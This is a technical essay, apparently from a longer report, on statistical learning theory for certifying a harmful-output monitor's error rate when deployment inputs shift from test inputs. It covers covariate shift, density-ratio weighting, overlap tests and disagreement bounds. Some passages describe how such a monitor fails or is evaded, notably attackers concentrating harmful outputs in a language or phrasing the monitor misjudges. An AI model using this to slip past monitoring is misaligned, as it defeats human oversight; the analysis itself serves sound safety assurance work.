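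For other classes of finite VC dimension, a random split can replace the alternation. The split divides 2k inputs at random into a source half and a target half. For any one disagreement set, the probability that the fractions of the two halves lying in the set differ by more than η/2 falls exponentially as k grows. The number of different disagreement sets among the 2k inputs grows only like a power of k. So for large k, some split keeps all the differences at most η/2, and the discrepancy is at most η.

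An error of 1/2 disproves sufficiency only if some classifier in H does well on the target, as a threshold does in both worlds. If H contained only the rule "always 0", a learner that returned that rule would always match the best classifier in H, however often the rule was wrong.

In world 2 every label is 0, so the joint error λ is 0, while in world 1 it is close to 1. Unlabelled target inputs and labelled source examples are therefore not enough even to distinguish the best possible value of λ from nearly the worst.

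The fixed classifier "always 0" makes no errors on the source, but its target error is 0 in world 2 and 100% in world 1. By the argument for the monitor, any valid 95% upper limit on its target error must therefore be 100% at least 95% of the time. So if developers assume only covariate shift, they cannot certify an error limit below 100% by measuring a tiny discrepancy between test and deployment inputs.

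### The order of the choices

Both theorems fix the input distributions Q and P first, then the learner and the sample sizes m and n, and finally the labelling. Every learner therefore fails on the same Q and P at every sample size, but the labelling on which it fails may depend on the learner and on m and n. More data does not solve the problem, because the proofs use only two labellings. Any given learner must fail on at least one of them at infinitely many sample sizes, so no learner eventually succeeds on both.

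The constructions are this strong because there is a complete lack of overlap. The paper remarks that a tiny source weight on the uncovered points changes nothing, which is true of sufficiency but not of the theorem as stated. Suppose the even points have total source probability q. As with the monitor's test set, a source sample of size m misses them all with probability at least 1 − mq, so in one of the worlds the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least (1 − mq)/2.

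If q is one in a million and there are six even points, however, each of them appears about 17 times on average in 100 million examples, and the learner can read off its label. Making the learner fail at a larger m therefore requires a smaller q, so the source distribution now depends on the sample size. This still refutes sufficiency, because the definition requires sample sizes that work for every task, fixed before anyone knows the task. In practice, though, some amount of source data is enough when there is overlap, whereas no amount helps without it. Developers cannot know how much they need unless they also assume a limit on the density ratio. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even then the samples must be large, though most of them can be unlabelled target inputs.

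### What the theorems settle about covariate shift

The 2006 result shows that a small discrepancy and a small joint error together are enough to bound the error rate on the new inputs. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either condition, and it adds nothing when both hold. Ben-David and colleagues call the assumption "in a sense irrelevant in this setting".

The two theorems prove only that no learner can succeed on every task without both a small discrepancy and a small joint error, although their titles use the word "necessity". In Example 7, reweighting succeeds even though the discrepancy is 1.8 out of a possible 2, because covariate shift holds and the source inputs cover the target region well, with a density ratio of 10. Covariate shift helps a great deal when developers can vouch for such coverage, but they cannot do so for the monitor.

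### A prior over labelling rules

Both theorems judge a learner by its worst task. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that this lets hard but rare tasks decide the matter. They keep covariate shift, with a single correct label for each input, but put a probability distribution over the possible tasks, each consisting of a source distribution, a target distribution and a labelling rule. The learner knows this prior and tries to minimise its average target error. (The paper writes p for the source and q for the target.)

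Given the samples, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior distribution over labelling rules, and so into a probability ρ(y | x) that the correct label of input x is y. The best possible learner chooses the most probable label for each input. Its average error is

e* = 1 − average over target inputs of max ρ(y | x), where the maximum is over the labels y.

Dong and colleagues then measure the remaining uncertainty by entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits, when the label is certain, to 1 bit, when both labels are equally probable. Let U be the average entropy of ρ(y | x) over target inputs. For two classes, Fano's inequality, a standard link between uncertainty and error, gives a lower bound for every learner:

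average error ≥ U²/4 + (e*)².

In the two worlds of Theorem 1 or 2, the data don't change the probability of either world. If each has probability 1/2, U is 1 bit, e* is 1/2, and the bound is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The theorems give the same error for a labelling chosen after seeing the learner, but here it is an average over the two worlds. If world 1 has probability 90%, the best learner predicts as if world 1 were the true one and errs 10% of the time on average. The bound is then only about 6.5%.

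The bound is much weaker when the uncertainty is confined to a few inputs. Suppose the labels are certain for all of the monitor's outputs except the 5% in the new language, where the two labels are equally probable. The best classifier then has an average error of 2.5%, while the bound is 0.125%. For two classes, e* is more useful than the bound, since anyone who has the posterior can calculate e* directly. For k > 2 classes, the corresponding bound is (U − 1)/log₂(k − 1), which is positive only when the average uncertainty U exceeds one bit.

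The analysis is strongest in its examples, which show when unlabelled target inputs are informative. In one, inputs lie on a circle and a straight line through the centre separates the two classes. If the source covers one quarter of the circle and the target covers the opposite quarter, they share no inputs, yet a learner with perfect source data makes no target errors, because a line through the centre always gives opposite points opposite labels. If the target is a neighbouring quarter and the line does not cross the source quarter, even the best learner has an average error of 25%.

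In another example, the target inputs lie on a vertical segment, and the prior guarantees that the line between the two classes passes through the segment's midpoint. A learner can therefore find the boundary from the unlabelled inputs, and needs only one labelled source example to determine which side has label 1. The discrepancy is at its maximum, but the best learner makes no errors. This does not contradict the 2010 theorems, because the prior excludes the second world.

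All of this requires a defensible prior. Dong and colleagues concede that practitioners often cannot specify the prior precisely, but suggest that they may be able to when source and target follow related probabilistic models. Given the prior, U is easy to estimate, because the average entropy over 10,000 unlabelled target inputs is within 0.02 bits of U more than 99.9% of the time.

A lower bound on error can be evidence against a safety claim, but it cannot establish one. A reviewer who considers both labels equally likely for each output in the new language should expect even the best classifier to have a target error of 2.5%, above the 2% in the claim. To accept the claim, that reviewer needs evidence about the labels in the new language or a reason to trust one labelling rule over the other.

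## Option one: assume the test inputs cover the deployment inputs

The two-worlds argument depends on a set of inputs that is common in deployment and almost absent from testing. Developers can respond by assuming that no such set exists. In addition to covariate shift, they assume that the density ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is at most B for every x, meaning that no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing.

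With B = 5, a language that makes up 5% of deployment outputs must make up at least 1% of test outputs. A test set of 10,000 would then contain about 100 or more labelled examples of it. A monitor that failed on the language would fail on those examples, so world 1 and world 2 would no longer produce the same data.

### Weighting the test errors

The method that uses this assumption is importance weighting, which counts each test error w(x) times instead of once. When there are finitely many possible inputs, the reason it works takes two lines:

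err_P(h) = sum over x of P(x) × Pr[h(x) ≠ y | x]

= sum over x of Q(x) × w(x) × Pr[h(x) ≠ y | x].

The last line is the average, under the source distribution, of a quantity that equals w(x) when h is wrong and 0 when h is right. Under covariate shift, Pr[h(x) ≠ y | x] is the same for P and Q. Overlap ensures that no term is lost from the sum, since P(x) = Q(x) × w(x) cannot hold where Q(x) is 0 and P(x) is not.

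Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 test outputs were computer code and the other 9,000 were prose, and that the monitor erred on 40 of the code outputs and 60 of the prose outputs. In deployment, half of the outputs are code. The ratio of deployment frequency to test frequency is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for code and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for prose, so the weighted error rate is (40 × 5 + 60 × 0.56)/10,000, or about 2.3%. This is above the 2% in the claim, although the same 100 errors gave a rate of only 1% in testing.

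### How tight the limit can be

The simplest limit does not need the weights. If no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing, the same is true of the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong, so err_P(h) ≤ B × err_Q(h). Ben-David (2012) states this inequality in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* and notes that it may become meaningless when the source error cannot be brought close to zero. For the monitor, B = 5 gives 5 × 1.18% = 5.9% and B = 50 gives 59%. The inequality supports the 2% claim only if B is at most about 1.7.

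Someone who knows w(x) for each test example can usually do better. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, analyse this case. Their starting point is Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any average of independent quantities that lie between 0 and B. With m test examples, the 95% limit is

weighted error rate + B × √(ln(20)/2m).

For 10,000 examples the added term is 6.1 percentage points at B = 5 and 61 points at B = 50. (Cortes and colleagues print a version that holds in both directions, which adds 6.8 and 68 points.)

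Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of the weighted errors between 0 and B. Most of them are 0, and a limit that takes account of their variance can be much smaller. Let d₂ be the source average of w², which is 1 when nothing shifts and never more than B. Cortes and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality to prove the limit

weighted error rate + 2B ln(20)/3m + √(2 d₂ ln(20)/m).

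If d₂ is as large as B allows, this adds 5.6 points at B = 5 and 18 points at B = 50. If B is 50 but large ratios are rare enough that d₂ is only 2, it adds 4.5 points.

This form still does not use the fact that errors are rare. The full theorem has a parameter, and setting it to one extreme replaces d₂ in the variance term with B × err_P(h). The unknown error then appears on both sides of the inequality, and solving for it gives an upper bound of 1.8% when B = 5 and the weighted error rate is 1%.

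Rejection sampling, an older method, does better still. It keeps each test example with probability w(x)/B and discards the rest. The remaining examples follow the target distribution exactly, so the exact binomial limit applies to them. Cortes and colleagues call the method wasteful because it keeps only one example in B. But if 2,000 examples remain and 20 are errors, the limit on the error rate is 1.45%.

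The table gives the full limits for 10,000 test examples, assuming the error rate is 1% before weighting, after weighting and among the examples kept.

| Method | What it needs | B = 5 | B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the ordinary limit by B | B | 5.9% | 59% |
| Hoeffding | B and every w(x) | 7.1% | 62% |
| Variance-based, with d₂ = B | B and every w(x) | 6.6% | 19% |
| Variance-based, using the rarity of errors | B and every w(x) | 1.8% | 6.4% |
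| Rejection sampling | B and every w(x) | 1.45% | 3.1% |

So whether the argument succeeds can depend on the method. At B = 5 the last two methods support the 2% claim, and at B = 50 none does. A reviewer given a Hoeffding limit should ask for a limit from one of the other methods before concluding that the evidence is too weak.

Weighting can work even if the ratio has no maximum. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and means of 0 and 0.05. The distributions are almost identical, with d₂ about 1.003, but their ratio grows without limit far from the centre, where neither puts much probability.

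Cortes and colleagues prove a limit that requires only a finite d₂, but it is far too loose to certify a monitor. The limit holds for every classifier in a class at once. For the simplest kind of class and 10,000 examples, it adds 21 percentage points to the measured error when the inputs don't shift and 30 points when d₂ is 2. When d₂ is infinite, even training can fail. In one simulation, the source inputs had 0.3 times the spread of the target inputs, and a classifier trained with the correct weights still had an error near 50% after 5,000 examples. Training succeeded at 0.75 times the spread, where d₂ is finite.

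### When the developers must estimate the ratio

Every row of the table except the first assumes that the developers know w exactly. They may know it if they drew the test set from a log using their own sampling rule, but usually they have only a sample of test inputs and a sample of deployment inputs, and must estimate the ratio from them. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) lists seven methods. A common one is to train a second classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are equally large and this classifier gives input x a probability e(x) of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is e(x)/(1 − e(x)). Small errors in e(x) change the estimate most where the ratio is large. For example, a probability of 0.98 gives a ratio of 49, and a probability of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99.

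If the estimated ratio is too low on inputs that the monitor misjudges, the weighted error rate is also too low, and more test data will not correct it. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen showed that no procedure can be both useful and valid for every unknown ratio. The confidence level of the method they offer instead falls short of the stated level by an amount of order n^(1/4) × √(r₁r₂), where n is the sample size, r₁ is the rate at which the error in the estimated ratio shrinks, and r₂ is the same rate for a second estimated function. Even if both errors shrink as fast as 1/√n, the rate for simple, correctly specified models, the shortfall at n = 10,000 is 0.1 times an unknown constant, while a 95% limit permits a total failure probability of 0.05.

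If the developers know B but nothing else about the ratio, they can hardly improve on multiplying by B. Suppose deployment consists entirely of one fifth of all possible texts, chosen at random, so that w is 5 on that fifth and 0 elsewhere. The monitor errs on 1% of test outputs. The target error is 5% if those errors all lie inside the fifth and 0 if they all lie outside it. As with the texts split at random into halves, the developers can't detect the split from a sample of realistic size, so a valid limit must be about 5% in either case.

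Ben-David and Urner proved a theorem of this kind for learning. Their assumptions favour the learner. Covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as likely in testing as in deployment (so B = 2), and the learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for the target. If there are N possible inputs, the learner still needs at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N) examples, labelled and unlabelled combined, to reach error ε with failure probability δ. For ε = δ = 5% and inputs made of 100 yes/no features, that is about 10¹⁵ examples.

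A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the class contains only the rules "always 0" and "always 1", and a random half of the inputs have label 1 while the rest have label 0. The source is uniform over all inputs and the target is uniform over one of the halves, so one rule is perfect on the target. To find out which, the learner has to determine which half the target inputs come from, and it gets almost no evidence until an unlabelled target input matches a labelled source input. As with shared birthdays in a room, matches become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the number of possible inputs.

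Real labelling rules are not random, and one can also assume that nearby inputs usually have the same label. With this added assumption, Ben-David reports a guarantee for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest source example. The limit on this classifier's error no longer depends on the number of possible inputs, but it includes a term that shrinks like m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of source examples and d is the number of input dimensions. At d = 100, halving this term takes 2¹⁰¹ times as many examples.

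Weighted conformal prediction applies the same weighting to prediction sets. Ordinary conformal prediction scores how badly each label fits an input, then chooses a cut-off so that the true labels of 95% of the calibration examples pass. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a weighted version in 2019, in which each calibration example counts in proportion to its density ratio w. If the ratio is known, the set contains the true label with probability 95%, averaged over calibration samples and new inputs. An input whose ratio is very large relative to the total weight gets the set of all labels, which is correct but uninformative. According to Qiu and colleagues, Lei and Candès later allowed an estimated ratio, while Park and colleagues gave a guarantee for each calibration sample that relies on knowing the ratio or on a limit on how quickly it varies. All of these methods require some knowledge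 of w or an assumption about it.

### Why a bounded ratio is rare when inputs have many features

Small differences between testing and deployment multiply across features. Suppose an input consists of 100 independent yes/no features, and each is "yes" 50% of the time in testing and 60% of the time in deployment. Each yes is 1.2 times as likely in deployment, so the ratio for the input with 100 yeses is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, which makes any limit that contains B useless here.

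That input will never occur, so the maximum exaggerates the problem, but the average is also large. Each feature multiplies d₂ by 1.04, so d₂ = 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50. Weighting leaves roughly m/d₂ effective examples, so a test set of 10,000 gives about 200 effective examples. With 200 such features, it gives about 4.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, study the same problem in medicine and economics, where researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. Treated and untreated people play the parts of deployment and test inputs. The researchers show that a bounded ratio forces the two groups to have nearly the same average features when there are many of them. Their argument gives a simple formula if the ratio is limited only from above, by B. For p features, the average gap between the source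 mean and the target mean of a feature is at most

√(v(B − 1)/p),

where v is the largest variance of the source inputs in any one direction. For 10,000 independent yes/no features that are "yes" half the time in testing, v is 1/4, so the frequencies may move by only 1 percentage point on average if B = 5, and by 3.5 points if B = 50. For normally distributed features, D'Amour and colleagues note, a ratio bounded on both sides is possible only if the two distributions are identical.

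This calculation depends on the features being independent, but the features of real text are strongly correlated. A change of language, for example, shifts thousands of word frequencies together. In that case v grows with p, and the formula allows large shifts. The coverage assumption is therefore most plausible when deployment differs from testing in a few broad ways that explain all the smaller differences.

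Developers can build a test around a short summary of each output, such as its language and the kind of task. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the ratio depends on an output only through this summary, overlap in the summary is enough for overlap in the full input. Developers can then count how often each combination of language and task occurs in deployment, and the ratio becomes a quotient of two frequencies that are easy to estimate, as with code and prose above. This assumes that within each combination, test outputs and deployment outputs come from the same distribution.

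*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that as researchers include more features, it becomes more plausible that the groups are comparable once those features are held fixed, but less plausible that the groups overlap. The same tradeoff applies to a monitor. The label for a given x is most likely to stay the same between testing and deployment when x is the output's full text and the conversation around it, but the ratio is then very large. If x is only a language and a task type, the ratio is small, but the share of harmful outputs among Spanish coding answers, for example, can easily change. A reviewer should check that a safety argument does not use the full text to justify covariate shift and only the language and task type to justify overlap.

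### What data can refute and what they cannot confirm

Checking overlap doesn't require labels, since overlap concerns only the inputs. For the monitor, the developers already have the two figures needed for the simplest check. The new language makes up 5% of deployment, and its source probability is at most 3 in 10,000. The ratio for that language is therefore at least 5%/0.03%, or about 167, so the developers cannot assume B = 5 or B = 50 for this deployment.

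Gaps in coverage that nobody has thought of are harder to find, but a second classifier, trained to tell test inputs from deployment inputs, can reveal some of them. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if every input is between 1/B and B times as likely in deployment as in testing, no classifier can correctly sort an equal mix of test and deployment inputs more than B/(B + 1) of the time. At B = 5, the limit is 83%. If a classifier exceeds the limit on fresh data by more than chance can explain, the assumed range of 1/B to B is wrong.

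*Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies* (Lei, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of check into a formal procedure. Researchers often judge overlap by plotting the estimated e(x) for both groups, or by taking the most extreme estimate at face value. The paper shows that the extreme estimate can be far too high or too low, even with a large sample and a correctly specified model. It defines the overlap slack as the largest number O such that e(x) stays between O and 1 − O for practically all inputs, and proposes computing an O-value from the data, which is a number that is at least O with 95% confidence.

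To compute an O-value, researchers split the data at random and train any classifier on one part to tell the groups apart. They then use the classifier to score each input in the other part and measure how far the groups' scores differ on average, in the tails, in rank order or in how accurately a cut-off separates them. A large difference implies a small slack. The O-value is valid at any sample size and for any classifier, because a poor classifier only makes it larger and so less informative.

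An O-value of 0.01 is strong evidence that somewhere the groups differ by a factor of 99 or more. An O-value of 0.4 is no evidence of good overlap, just as a large p-value is no evidence that a hypothesis is true. Lei and colleagues explain that no method can do better without assumptions, because the extreme values of e(x) could always fall on a set of inputs so small that the sample contains almost none of them, with e(x) equal to 0.5 everywhere else. A single gap that small would be harmless for an error limit, because it holds little deployment probability. But many tiny gaps, spread so that no sample reveals them, can add up to most of deployment, as in the earlier example of texts split at random.

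Some teams instead test whether the two sets of inputs come from the same distribution. Lei and colleagues point out that this is a stricter condition than coverage. If e(x) varies between 0.4 and 0.6, the distributions differ, and a test on a large sample will detect the difference, but the ratio never exceeds 1.5. Multiplying the monitor's limit by 1.5 gives 1.8%, which still supports the claim.

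*Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2024) proposes a test in which rejection indicates that overlap problems are mild or absent. The test uses only a few of the most extreme values of e(x). This does not contradict Lei and colleagues, whose argument concerns guarantees for every distribution at a fixed sample size. A test that can give evidence of adequate overlap has to assume some regularity in how the extreme values behave, and a safety argument that cites such a test should state that assumption and defend it for the inputs in question.

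These checks cover only the deployment inputs collected so far, and attackers can change what comes later. Qiu and colleagues count adversarial changes to an input as covariate shift, because the true label stays the same. In that sense covariate shift is easy to defend as an assumption, but a bound on the ratio is harder to defend. An attacker who finds a phrasing that the monitor misclassifies will use it as often as possible, and a phrasing that made up one test output in 100,000 may become one deployment output in 100. A bound of 1.7 on the ratio would mean that no group of users could make any kind of input even twice as common as it was in testing.

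### Covering most of deployment

Assuming full coverage is hopeless for the monitor, but the developers can still assume coverage for the part of deployment that resembles the test. They count every output in the rest as an error. If a share α of deployment is uncovered and the other outputs have the same distribution as the test outputs, the limit is

(1 − α) × 1.18% + α,

which for α = 5% is the worst-case figure of 6.1% from before. If the ratio for the other 95% of outputs may be as high as 2, the limit becomes 0.95 × 2 × 1.18% + 5%, or 7.2%.

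The 5% figure also comes from data, say a pilot in which 50 of 1,000 outputs were in the new language. To be 95% sure of the overall limit, the developers can compute the limits on the share and on the test error at 97.5% confidence each. The share may then be as high as 6.5% and the test error as high as 1.21%, which gives an overall limit of 7.7%. A pilot of a million outputs would lower this to 6.2%.

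Weighting alone would hide the gap. In the monitor's case, the ratio is 0.95 for every output in the test set, so the weighted error rate is 0.95%, slightly lower than the rate in testing. A careful analyst would notice that the weights average 0.95, when they should average 1 under the source distribution, and that the shortfall is exactly the missing 5%. But many analysts divide the weights by their sum, a step that Cortes and colleagues also study. Here, that restores every weight to 1 and returns the limit to 1.2%, the same limit as without the new language.

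Capping the weights has a similar effect. Practitioners often replace every ratio above some value θ with θ. This keeps a few examples from dominating the average but lowers the estimated error. To keep the limit valid, the developers must add to the estimate the share of deployment inputs whose ratio exceeds θ, which treats those inputs as uncovered. With the 100 yes/no features and a cap of 50, that share is about 18%.

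Covered and uncovered inputs are not always separated by something as clear as language. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) proposes a way to describe the covered region in terms that decision-makers can understand. The method requires that e(x) stay away from 0 and 1 and that the input lie where the data are reasonably dense, because an estimate of e(x) can look moderate even for an input unlike any in either group. A reviewer of a safety argument can also use such a description to check whether a given output falls inside the covered region.

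The covered region may also be small. D'Amour and colleagues show that if a classifier separates the two piles with 99% accuracy, at most 6% of the pooled inputs can have a ratio between 1/5 and 5. Nearly all deployment inputs would then count as uncovered, and the limit would be close to 100%.

The 2% claim for the monitor allows at most about 0.8% of deployment inputs to be uncovered, and the new language alone accounts for six times that share. To bring the limit below 2% without labels from the new language, the developers need an assumption that connects the monitor's errors in that language with something they have already measured.

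## Option two: assume one rule is accurate on both test and deployment inputs

Suppose some classifier g is accurate both on the test outputs and in deployment, including on new language. If the monitor h rarely disagrees with g in deployment, then h is rarely wrong there. Counting disagreements between two classifiers requires no labels. The developers don't have to know which classifier g is, only that their class H contains one. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) turned this idea into a bound on the error in deployment. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David and colleagues) gives the version now in general use.

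### The bound in three steps

Let g be the classifier in H that attains the joint error, so that err_Q(g) + err_P(g) = λ. Let h be any classifier in H, and write P(h ≠ g) for the probability that the two disagree on a target input. Three inequalities lead from the source error of h to its target error:

err_P(h) ≤ err_P(g) + P(h ≠ g), because wherever h is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree.

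For any two classifiers h and g in H, the disagreement rates under P and Q differ by at most half the discrepancy d, so P(h ≠ g) ≤ Q(h ≠ g) + d/2.

Q(h ≠ g) ≤ err_Q(h) + err_Q(g), because wherever the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

Substituting the third line into the second and the second into the first gives

err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + d/2 + λ.

The first and third lines use the triangle inequality for classification error. The derivation does not assume covariate shift. If the labelling rule changes between testing and deployment, no classifier can match both versions, so λ grows.

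The 2006 theorem used a different distance between source and target. It compared how often their inputs fall in the set that one classifier labels 1, rather than the set on which two classifiers disagree. That distance can miss a shift entirely. Let each input be a pair of bits, and let H contain two rules, "answer with the first bit" and "answer with the second bit". The source produces (0,0) and (1,1) equally often, the target produces (0,1) and (1,0) equally often, and the first bit is always the true label. Each rule answers 1 half the time on both source and target, so the 2006 distance is 0, and λ is 0 because the first rule is always right. The bound would then limit the second rule's target error to 0, but that rule is wrong on every target input. Counting disagreements gives d/2 = 1 and a correct limit of 100%. The common shortcut of training one classifier to separate source inputs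 from target inputs estimates the 2006 distance, so a reviewer should check which distance an argument uses.

### Which terms the developers can measure

The labelled test set limits the first term to 1.18%, so the bound can prove the 2% claim only if d/2 and λ together add at most about 0.8 percentage points.

The discrepancy needs only unlabelled inputs, but it needs many of them. With m inputs from each distribution and a class of VC dimension D, the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues adds a sampling term of

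4 × √((2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m).

For the simplest classes, with D = 1, this comes to 19 percentage points at m = 10,000 and δ = 5%. It falls to 0.8 points only at about 9 million inputs from each side. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features, the size Ben-David and colleagues used on product reviews, reaching 0.8 points takes nearly 20 billion. Sharper inequalities would reduce these numbers, but finding the largest disagreement over all pairs in H would still be computationally intractable, even for linear classifiers. Practitioners instead train a classifier to separate test inputs from deployment inputs and use its accuracy. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this gives a lower estimate of the distance, whereas a valid error limit needs an upper one.

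The joint error is harder still, because one of its two terms is an error rate on target labels. Without a shift, a test reveals a bad choice of H because every classifier in H does badly on it. After a shift, as the 2006 paper notes, H can contain a perfect classifier for the source but no good one for the target. Source labels give a lower limit on the joint error λ, which is never smaller than the lowest source error in H. If every classifier in H errs on at least 1% of test inputs, λ is at least 1%. Source labels give no upper limit below 100%.

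Researchers usually assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues treat it as negligible for reviews of books, DVDs, clothing, electronics and kitchen goods. They argue that a single sentiment classifier, which gives positive words positive weight and negative words negative weight, is probably good for all products. They also say that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

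### Choosing the class

The bound holds for any class H that contains the monitor, so the developers can choose H to make the bound small. Shrinking H lowers d but raises λ.

Let H contain only the cut-offs on the monitor's harm score. Two cut-offs disagree on the outputs that score between them, so d depends only on how often each range of scores occurs. In the earlier breakdown of its 100 errors, the monitor flagged 2.2% of test outputs. Suppose it cannot process the new language and gives outputs in it the same spread of scores as the outputs it normally leaves unflagged. The score distribution then barely changes, and d/2 is about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who treated λ as negligible would report a limit of 1.3%.

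Now suppose that 40% of the outputs in the new language are harmful, perhaps because attackers have noticed that the monitor does not work in it. The monitor misses them all, so its target error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%. No cut-off does much better, because any that caught these outputs would also flag ordinary ones with the same scores. If the present cut-off is the best one, λ is 1% + 2.95%, or about 4%. The bound still holds, but the added error appears only in λ, which nobody measured.

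A richer class can make λ small, and the 2006 paper defends its assumption on this basis, arguing that when H is rich enough, the labelling rule is usually about equally simple in testing and deployment. But if H contains two classifiers that agree on every output except those in the new language, they disagree with probability 5% in deployment and 0 in testing, so d/2 is at least 5%. The limit is then at least 6.2%, slightly worse than the 6.1% that the developers got by counting every output in the new language as an error. To support the 2% claim, no two classifiers in H that agree on the test outputs can differ on more than about a sixth of the outputs in the new language. A class built on the features of modern language models would fail this condition, because those models identify languages easily.

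The 2006 paper reports an experiment in which a program was trained to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and then applied to biomedical abstracts. The experiment compared three sets of features.

| Features | Source training loss | Estimated distance (0 to 2) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
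| 200 learned from which words occur together | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With all the features, half the distance is 0.9, so the bound allows an error of 90% or more for a program that got about 25% of words wrong. Random combinations made the two kinds of text look alike by discarding most of the information the task required. The third set of features did best, but confirming that it had kept the right information required target labels.

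Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 published bounds of this kind. Even under covariate shift and overlap, 22 of them contain a term that requires target labels to estimate, and none of the 25 papers had computed its whole bound on data. Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds for neural networks on images of digits and on X-rays, in tasks that met both conditions. Every limit exceeded 100% until they used part of the data for a first stage of training and counted only what the network learned afterwards in the bound. Much of the looseness came from terms for generalising from a training sample. Testing a finished monitor on fresh examples avoids those terms, but a safety argument still has to deal with d and λ. Breitholtz and Johansson call the assumption of a small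 λ untestable and add that it does not follow from covariate shift and overlap.

### Making the inputs look alike

A rich class makes d large, so many researchers train a network to produce features on which source and target look the same. In domain-adversarial training, one network learns to tell source features from target features, while another learns features that make this difficult but still allow accurate classification of the source. When this works, both d and the source error are close to zero.

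Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the target error can nevertheless be 100%. In their example, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is right about every input in both places, so λ = 0 for a class that contains it. The feature map then adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is zero under any measure. But source features have label 1 above 1/2, while target features have label 1 below it. At every point, any classifier on these features is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so its two errors always add up to 1, and a classifier with zero source error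 has a target error of 100%.

The feature map raised λ from 0 to 1, and the developers could not have detected this from the source labels or the matched features. They therefore have to show that λ is small for the same features on which they measured d. People can apply one rule of harm to the full text in any language, but that does not establish a small λ for a monitor that receives only a compressed representation of the text.

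Differences in class frequency cause a related failure. Suppose 2% of test outputs and 10% of deployment outputs are harmful, but the features have the same distribution in both sets. Any classifier on those features then flags the same share f of outputs in both. Its test error is at least the gap between f and 2%, and its deployment error is at least the gap between f and 10%, so the two errors add up to at least 8%. A monitor with a 1% test error would have a deployment error of at least 7%.

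Zhao and colleagues prove a version that also covers imperfect matching:

err_Q(h) + err_P(h) ≥ ½ × (J_labels − J_features)².

Here J is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. J_labels is the distance between the class frequencies of source and target, J_features is the distance between their feature distributions, and the inequality applies when J_labels is larger. When the features match exactly, the inequality is weaker than the direct argument and gives only 1.1% in the case above. Zhao and colleagues note that it gives 0 on their counterexample, where each class makes up half of both source and target. The errors there still add up to 1, so matching the features can fail even when the class frequencies are equal.

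In their experiments on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, target accuracy rose within the first ten training steps and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The collections have different class frequencies, so the inequality would lead us to expect this decline, though it could also have other causes.

The same paper offers a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. As printed, the bound applies to every class H, but it needs the labelling rule itself to belong to H. The twelve-point example in the 2010 impossibility paper is a counterexample when that condition is not met. Covariate shift holds there and the discrepancy term for thresholds is 1/6, so the bound would limit the target error of the rule "always 0" to 17%, yet that rule is wrong on every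 target input. Mohri states the condition for his own bound of this form in *Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides. Covariate shift alone therefore does not justify dropping λ.

### A limit for one classifier

The discrepancy d covers every pair of classifiers in H, but a safety argument is about one monitor. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* fixes h and varies only the other classifier. Its disagreement discrepancy is

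Δ(h, h′) = P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′).

If y* is the true labelling rule, then err_P(h) = err_Q(h) + Δ(h, y*), because h is wrong exactly where it disagrees with y*. Computing Δ(h, y*) requires target labels, so the method searches for a substitute for y*, called the critic h′, that agrees with h on source inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on target inputs.

With two classes the search is easy to describe. Label each source input with the monitor's verdict and each target input with the opposite of its verdict, then train a linear classifier on the monitor's internal features. If the critic succeeds, a simple rule exists that fits the test about as well as the monitor does and implies many errors in deployment. If every attempt fails, no simple rule of that kind seems to exist. The assumption that replaces λ is that the critic does at least as much damage as the truth: Δ(h, y*)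 ≤ Δ(h, h′). Under it, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err_P(h) ≤ measured err_Q(h) + measured Δ(h, h′) + √((n_Q + 4n_P) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_Q n_P)),

where n_Q and n_P are the numbers of source and target inputs set aside for the evaluation.

This bound can be much tighter than the one with d. Two classifiers chosen freely from H may differ on all target inputs and no source inputs, which makes d/2 equal to 1. A critic that has to agree with a given h on the source inputs may disagree with it on at most half of the target inputs, which gives a bound of 50%.

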